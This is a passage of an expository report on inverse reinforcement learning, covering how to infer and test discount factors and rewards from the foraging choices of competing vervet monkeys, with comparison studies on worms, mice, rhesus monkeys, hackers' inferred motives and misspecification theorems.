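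The original records include threats and retreats, but Zheng removed them because there was too little information to assign them a reward. A monkey that fled an attack therefore appears to have moved by choice. The records also suggest that subordinates often stop after visiting a few platforms even when food remains, perhaps to avoid provoking the dominant. In the model, stopping early looks like a lack of interest in later food.

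#### Time and the missing first choice

Some monkeys may have taken longer over each step. If dominants and subordinates were equally patient per second, subordinates' steps would have to last 2.7 times as long as dominants' to produce γ = 0.654 instead of 0.855. This is conceivable if subordinates wait and watch. But for subordinates to be as patient per second as lone monkeys, which had γ = 0.98, their steps would have to last 21 times as long as lone monkeys' steps, which is much less plausible.

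How Zheng coded time may also have affected the estimates. If one monkey was busy with the banana while the other visited three corn platforms, the first appears in the data to have decided three times to stay. When one monkey's record ended first, Zheng filled the rest with staying. Dominants usually got the banana, so counting one stay as several probably affected them more and does not easily explain a lower γ for subordinates. It could help explain why both ranks appear less patient than lone monkeys, as could the change in the reward for staying.

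The model does not include skill with the box, and this omission could create a false difference between ranks. Slow monkeys rush for the banana more often. Skill may also differ systematically between high-ranking and low-ranking monkeys, since *Monkeys who experience more feeding competition utilize social information*, which used the same experiment, links faster learning to facing more competition.

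The missing first choice matters more in trials with a rival than in solitary ones. Low-ranking monkeys tended to rush for the banana while the dominant monkey was still on its way, so the rush was over by the time both were on platforms and the modelled part of the trial began. If the subordinate had already reached the banana, only corn was left. The remaining trials overrepresent situations in which a subordinate has a dominant monkey close by and good reason to be cautious.

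Even in those situations, the fitted model describes the behaviour poorly. In the example with two monkeys on neighbouring corn platforms, the model's subordinate stays put 89 per cent of the time. Across all positions of the dominant, real subordinates on that platform stayed 33 per cent of the time and moved to a neighbouring corn platform 61 per cent of the time.

#### Different monkeys in each group

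"Dominant" and "subordinate" describe a monkey's position relative to its rival, so a middle-ranking monkey could be in either group depending on which monkey it met. Some monkeys may also plan better than others. Teichroeb, whose laboratory ran the experiments, told the University of Toronto Scarborough that some monkeys never worked out the best route. If poor planners were more common among subordinates, the pooled estimates would make low rank look like the cause of their impatience.

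The field data show that a monkey's behaviour depends on which rivals are nearby and how soon they can arrive, but not that its γ depends on its rank. Zheng calls the competition models prototypes and advises caution in interpreting them.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Zheng proposes several changes to the model that would need no new data. The model could let monkeys leave the trial, or try to take food and fail, with the chance of failure estimated from the records. The state could also include how many platforms each monkey has already visited, to account for subordinates that stop early. Zheng doubts that adding the option to leave would improve the competition model, since leaving and staying bring the same food and require the same travel.

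Zheng suggests that new experiments record when each monkey arrives and leaves, and track its position before it reaches the first platform. The model could then include handling time and the first choice. More platforms would allow longer sequences, because two monkeys that keep moving can empty five platforms in three steps. A third kind of food, or several bananas, would produce more varied choices and could help separate the food weight from γ.

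Zheng also recommends choosing which monkeys compete instead of waiting for them to turn up. Experimenters could then test the same middle-ranking monkey against a dominant and a subordinate rival, so that any difference in its behaviour could not come from comparing different animals. The reward would still need a separate term for fear of the dominant rival.

Some suitable data may already exist. Zheng mentions an experiment in which Japanese macaques collected peanuts from six platforms arranged in a Z, while cameras recorded how long they spent at each. The Z shape would help distinguish monkeys that plan ahead from those that always go to the nearest platform.

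Nobody appears to have published a follow-up that estimates γ for the vervets. *MA-UITD* (2026) includes a reward that depends on how close the other animal is, which Zheng's model lacks. It inferred a separate reward function for each mouse in pairs that had to meet at the same place to get a reward. These functions were limited to the positions of the two mice and the distance between them, because otherwise far too many reward functions would have fitted the data.

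In one pair, the leader's reward depended mainly on its location, while the follower's depended more on being close to its partner. A similar reward term could measure a subordinate vervet's preference for keeping away from a dominant. The observer would still need choices in which the distance to the dominant and the delay to the food vary independently to separate that preference from γ.

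## Testing whether a fitted model is right

A fitted model can be right about an agent's choices, about the agent's true reward and discount factor, and about what the agent will do when conditions change. A model that predicts choices well may still be wrong about the other two.

In the earlier example, a monkey with γ = 0.9 chose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R = 2 one step later. A model with γ = 0.6 and R = 3 predicts those choices perfectly but fails when the delay increases to two steps.

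A model with the true parameters can also predict individual choices poorly. The monkey waits in 69 per cent of one-step trials, so an observer who knew everything except its preference shocks would guess wrong in 31 per cent of them.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

The most common test is to fit the model to some of the trials and score it on the others. The usual score is the held-out log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice the agent made. A model that has fitted noise in the data will score worse on the held-out trials than on the trials used to fit it.

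The score needs to be compared with the best achievable score. In the one-step trials, random guessing scores −0.69 per trial and the true model scores −0.62. No model can beat the true model on average, so a score close to that of random guessing does not prove that a model is wrong.

A simple table of past choice frequencies is a hard baseline for a reward model to beat. After enough one-step trials, an observer who always predicts a 69 per cent chance of waiting does as well as one who knows the monkey's reward and γ. The reward model predicts better when data are scarce or the situation is new. For two competing vervets, a frequency table needs separate probabilities for each of 240 states, whereas Zheng's model has three fitted numbers.

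Other comparison models can use the agent's recent history. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), the best models of how mice chose at three-way junctions left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for guessing. This is equivalent to giving the mouse's actual choice a probability of 42 per cent instead of 33. The researchers offer the figure as a benchmark, and a reward model that leaves more uncertainty is missing some pattern in the behaviour.

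*Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) uses finite-state controllers, which have a few memory states and rules for acting in each, but no reward function. In one application, mice chose between two ports, one that gave water 80 per cent of the time and one that gave it 20 per cent of the time. These rates had a 2 per cent chance of swapping after each trial. The researchers fitted the controllers to 126 sequences of choices and scored them on another 33. If a controller predicted a monkey's choices as well as a reward model did, the reward model's score would not be evidence that the monkey was maximising the inferred reward.

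The result also depends on which trials the observer leaves out. If the observer fits and tests a model on trials from the same monkey, the model can score well by capturing that monkey's habits. Leaving out all of a monkey's trials is a harder test, and a more relevant one if the observer wants to draw conclusions about vervets in general.

### Recovering parameters that are already known

Nobody knows a real monkey's γ, but an observer can check the fitting method on simulated monkeys. The observer picks a reward and a γ, simulates as many trials as the real experiment has, fits the model to them, and repeats this many times. If the estimates are wrong on average, the method is biased or the search is failing. If they vary widely, the experiment is too small or the data do not determine γ.

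An experimenter can learn how much the estimates of γ will vary before testing any animals. For example, suppose the monkey with γ = 0.9 and R = 2 has 100 trials at a delay of one step and 100 at two steps. The estimates of γ will have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an estimate of 0.75 would not be unusual. With 1,000 trials at each delay, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05.

Simulations are useful for studying people too. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people what they prefer would not provide a reliable standard, because the same unknown biases might affect their answers.

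The weakness of this test is that the simulated agents usually behave exactly as the model assumes. The observer should also simulate agents that break an assumption, such as a monkey that always walks to the nearest platform with food or one that fears its rival. If the method returns a precise γ for a simulated monkey that never plans ahead, a precise γ for a real monkey is not evidence of planning.

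### Simulating whole trials

A held-out likelihood usually scores each choice from the situation the agent was really in, so an error in one prediction does not affect the next. If the observer instead lets the model run for a whole trial, small errors can add up. The observer can then compare how far the simulated and real animals walk, which platforms they visit first and how much food they collect. In this kind of comparison, Zheng's simulated vervets collected more food than the real ones when competing.

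Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, combined several tests in a study of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Worms raised with food at 20°C tend to move towards that temperature. The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates that were warmer at one end, tracked them for an hour, and inferred how much they valued different temperatures and rates of temperature change. They first confirmed that the method worked on artificial data, then checked the results in four ways:

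- A model that included the rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002).
- Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 and 25°C gathered around 20°C, as real ones do.
- The inferred strategies did not appear by chance in data representing worms that wandered at random.
- A second strain of worm, which lacked a pair of neurons apparently not needed for the task, gave similar results.

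The simulated worms started at temperatures that the real ones had already experienced, so this check provides little evidence about new conditions. A more informative result is that, in the fitted model, worms sometimes follow a line of constant temperature. These lines were straight on the plates in this study, but earlier researchers had seen worms move in circles on plates where the lines were circular. The inferred strategy therefore explains behaviour that the researchers did not use to fit the model.

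In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) modelled animals' rewards as able to change over time. They found that mice catching crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial, and that the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned. In both cases, the models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that shared key features with the mice's own.

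These results support the models as descriptions of what the mice did, but they do not establish how much the mice cared about the future, because a different γ with different rewards could usually make the same predictions.

Animals probably change objectives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) reports that models in which rewards switch and depend on past events describe animal behaviour better than models without this history. But flexible rewards make it easier to mistake a change in circumstances for a change in what the animal wants. A vervet that turns from corn to a banana when a rival appears may have the same preferences throughout. If the observer leaves the rival out of the state, the model can explain the turn only as a new objective.

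Even realistic simulated behaviour can come from the wrong mechanism. *The digital sphinx* (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly, although no animal is built this way. The paper presents it as a warning against judging biological models by their behaviour alone.

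### Changing the conditions

In a transfer test, the observer fits the model in one set of conditions and uses it to predict behaviour in another. This can reveal that the observer left a rival's thefts out of the model and so mistook the effective discount factor for γ. Held-out trials with the rival present cannot reveal this mistake.

With h = 1/3, the monkey in the example has an effective discount factor of 0.6. In solitary trials with a two-step delay, the correct model predicts that the monkey will wait 65 per cent of the time, and the model without thefts predicts 43 per cent. Forty such trials would give about an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model without thefts.

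A model with the wrong parameters can pass a transfer test if the errors do not affect its predictions for the new conditions. Suppose an observer had known h, tested only a one-step delay, and inferred γ = 0.6 and R = 3. This model correctly predicts that the monkey waits in 55 per cent of trials with the rival and 69 per cent without it. The observer would have to change the delay to discover the error.

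When a model fails, the observer still has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong, so it helps to change them one at a time.

### Four rhesus monkeys in two tasks

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested whether discount rates from a standard laboratory task could predict choices in a foraging task. Four male rhesus monkeys did both tasks in the same sessions, choosing options on a screen by looking at them.

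In the standard task, a monkey chose between a smaller drink sooner and a larger one later, with delays of up to 6 seconds. In the foraging task, it could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. If it left, it got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the session, and then the drink returned to its full size. An impatient monkey should stay too long, because leaving means a long wait.

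Blanchard and Hayden fitted a hyperbolic discount rate k to each monkey's choices in the standard task and used it to predict when the monkey would leave a patch. They compared this with a model that had no fitted parameters and assumed the monkey maximised its intake per second. The last two columns give the average prediction errors in standard deviations. A positive number means the monkey left earlier than predicted.

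| Monkey | k per second | Time for a drink to lose half its value | Error using k | Error assuming maximum intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.768 | 1.3 s | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.426 | 2.3 s | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| H | 0.496 | 2.0 s | 0.67 | −0.19 |
| J | 0.380 | 2.6 s | 0.70 | −0.09 |

All four monkeys were much more patient than their discount rates implied. A monkey's discount rate on a given day also did not predict whether it stayed too long in patches that day. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.24, and none was clearly different from zero. With only 12 to 30 sessions per monkey, though, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

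Blanchard and Hayden suggest that the monkeys did not understand the standard task. Every trial lasted 6 seconds whichever drink the monkey chose, because a shorter delay before the drink meant a longer wait after it. Suppose a monkey could have 135 microlitres after 1 second or 212 after 4. If it overlooked the wait after the drink and counted only the delay before it and the 1-second gap between trials, the smaller drink would seem to bring 67.5 microlitres per second and the larger one only 42.4. A perfectly patient monkey would then take the smaller drink and look impulsive.

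The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The predictions also assumed a particular way that monkeys add up a series of discounted rewards, so k may not account for all of the error. Either way, an observer should be wary of using a monkey's γ from a standard choice task to model its foraging among rivals. Measuring γ in the same foraging task with the rival absent is safer.

### Testing the inferred motives of hackers

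Shinde and Doshi's study of hackers shows how hard it is to test inferred preferences when nobody can ask the people involved or repeat the situation. The data came from six attacks, each with between 7 and 55 actions, that security testers carried out for DARPA, the American defence research agency. The model described the attacker's choices on the target computer but did not treat the defender as a player.

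Shinde and Doshi compared two IRL methods and found that they ranked the six possible preferences similarly, with rank correlations of 0.94 for four of the attacks and 0.82 and 0.77 for the other two. They also compared the results with a list of features taken from accounts of the attacks. For five attacks, the highest-weighted preferences matched the list exactly, and for the sixth there was one extra.

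This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the accounts and the inferred preferences describe the same actions. For example, the model treats deleting evidence as a sign of a preference for evasion, so an attacker who deletes files will get a high weight on evasion, and the account of the attack will mention evasion too. The match shows that the method summarised the attack correctly, but not that it identified the attacker's motives.

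One attacker did not gain higher privileges on the computer and left a downloaded file behind. The method gave this attacker negative weights on impact and evasion. Shinde and Doshi count this as a success, but an attacker who wanted both and could not achieve them would have left a similar record. An observer could make the same mistake by concluding that a subordinate monkey that never reaches the banana does not want it.

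Shinde and Doshi also compared the value of each recorded attack with that of 1,000 simulated ones. They calculated both values from what the method had learned, so the comparison tests how well the model imitates the attacker, not whether the learned reward is correct.

Shinde and Doshi propose that preferences could identify an attacker even when the attacker's tools change. To test this, a researcher could infer preferences from one attack and predict how the same attacker would act against a different defence. They suggest simulating attacks on other computers as future work.

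### When the model of behaviour is wrong

To infer a reward, the observer needs a rule that connects rewards to behaviour, such as softmax choice. Animals and people never follow such a rule exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the rule are harmless when the observer has unlimited data.

Suppose the observer applies the softmax formula to ordinary Q values, but the agent's noise has some other form. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policy if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. For the reward to rank all other policies correctly too, the observer can be wrong only about the temperature σ. The same limit on ranking applies if the observer uses the soft Bellman equation. An observer who assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly has no such guarantee if that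 assumption is wrong in any way.

None of these rules protects against an error in γ or in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a small error in either is not guaranteed to have a small effect. The inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the agent's own, however close the assumed γ is to the true one.

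For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes a two-step path with rewards of 0 and then 2, which it values at 1.8. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 could infer rewards of 891.8 and then −1,000, because 891.8 − 0.89 × 1,000 is also 1.8. If a machine used these rewards with the correct γ of 0.9, it would value the path at −8.2 and avoid it.

Such rewards are implausible, and we can rule them out with the modest assumption that every reward is between −10 and 10. The error in the path's value is then at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but warn that the true reward has to be among those that remain.

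Errors in the transition probabilities are likely when there are rivals, because those probabilities include the risk of theft. Skalse and Abate also show that without restrictions on the reward, even a correct model cannot guarantee good predictions after the transitions change. Suppose a rival steals the monkey's delayed food a third of the time. If the food is worth 2 to the monkey and a theft is worth 0, waiting is worth 1.33 on average. The average is the same if the food is worth 0.5 and the monkey enjoys being robbed, so that a theft is worth 3. These two sets of values lead to different choices once the rival leaves, but the observer can exclude the second by assuming that stolen food is worth nothing to the monkey.

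These theorems describe the worst case, not the typical error. Roughly correct models of a bias worked well in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but the small random environments had only 64 possible reward functions, which excluded extreme rewards like those in the example. In a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate accept that better behavioural models reduce errors and that observing an agent in several environments reduces ambiguity. They ask how accurate a model has to be before its inferences are safe to use.

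### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they show that an observer who does not know how well the agent plans can fit any reward function to any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner.

A monkey that always goes to the banana may want it and plan well, may find whatever it does rewarding and never look ahead, or may hate bananas and always choose the worst option available. A machine that tries to help such an agent can do badly if it acts on the wrong explanation. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

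Choosing the simplest explanation may not lead the observer to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the monkey that hates bananas and plans badly is about as simple to describe as the one that likes them and plans well. The monkey that finds whatever it does rewarding may be simpler than either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic description of human biases and preferences is more complicated than these odd alternatives.

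A transfer test can rule out some of these explanations. An observer who assumed that the monkey found its old route rewarding would predict that it keeps taking that route after its rival leaves. If the monkey takes a new route instead, the prediction is wrong. The observer could then add a reward for the new route, but could not have known to do so in advance. No transfer test can rule out the explanation that the monkey hates bananas, because that monkey would make the same choices in every condition as one that likes them.

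Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planning and reward, together with enough data, will determine the rest. For a hungry monkey, it is enough to assume that it would rather eat a banana than avoid one, which few people would dispute. Assumptions about people are more controversial. Observers may disagree about whether someone who walks into a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café is making a mistake or doing what they really want.

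### A protocol for agents with rivals

An experimenter who wanted to infer a monkey's γ in competition could combine these tests as follows:

1. Simulate the planned experiment and check that the method recovers known values of γ. Include some monkeys that fear the rival and some that just go to the nearest food.
2. Estimate the risk of theft from a separate record of what the rival does, and carry the uncertainty in this estimate through to γ.
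3. Fit the model to trials with the rival present, using at least two delays. Leave out some animals and compare the model's score on them with that of a frequency table.
4. Before removing the rival, write down what the model predicts for solitary trials, including trials at a new delay. Do the same for a model that ignores theft and has a lower γ.
5. Run the solitary trials with the same foods and platforms. Test some monkeys alone first and others with the rival first, so that practice or hunger does not look like an effect of competition.
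6. Bring the rival back but restrict its access to the food. If h falls from 1/3 to 0.1, the monkey with γ = 0.9 and R = 2 should wait in 58 per cent of two-step trials instead of 43 per cent. A monkey that was only afraid of the rival should not change its behaviour.
7. Report every value of γ that is consistent with all the results, along with any alternative model that predicted them equally well.
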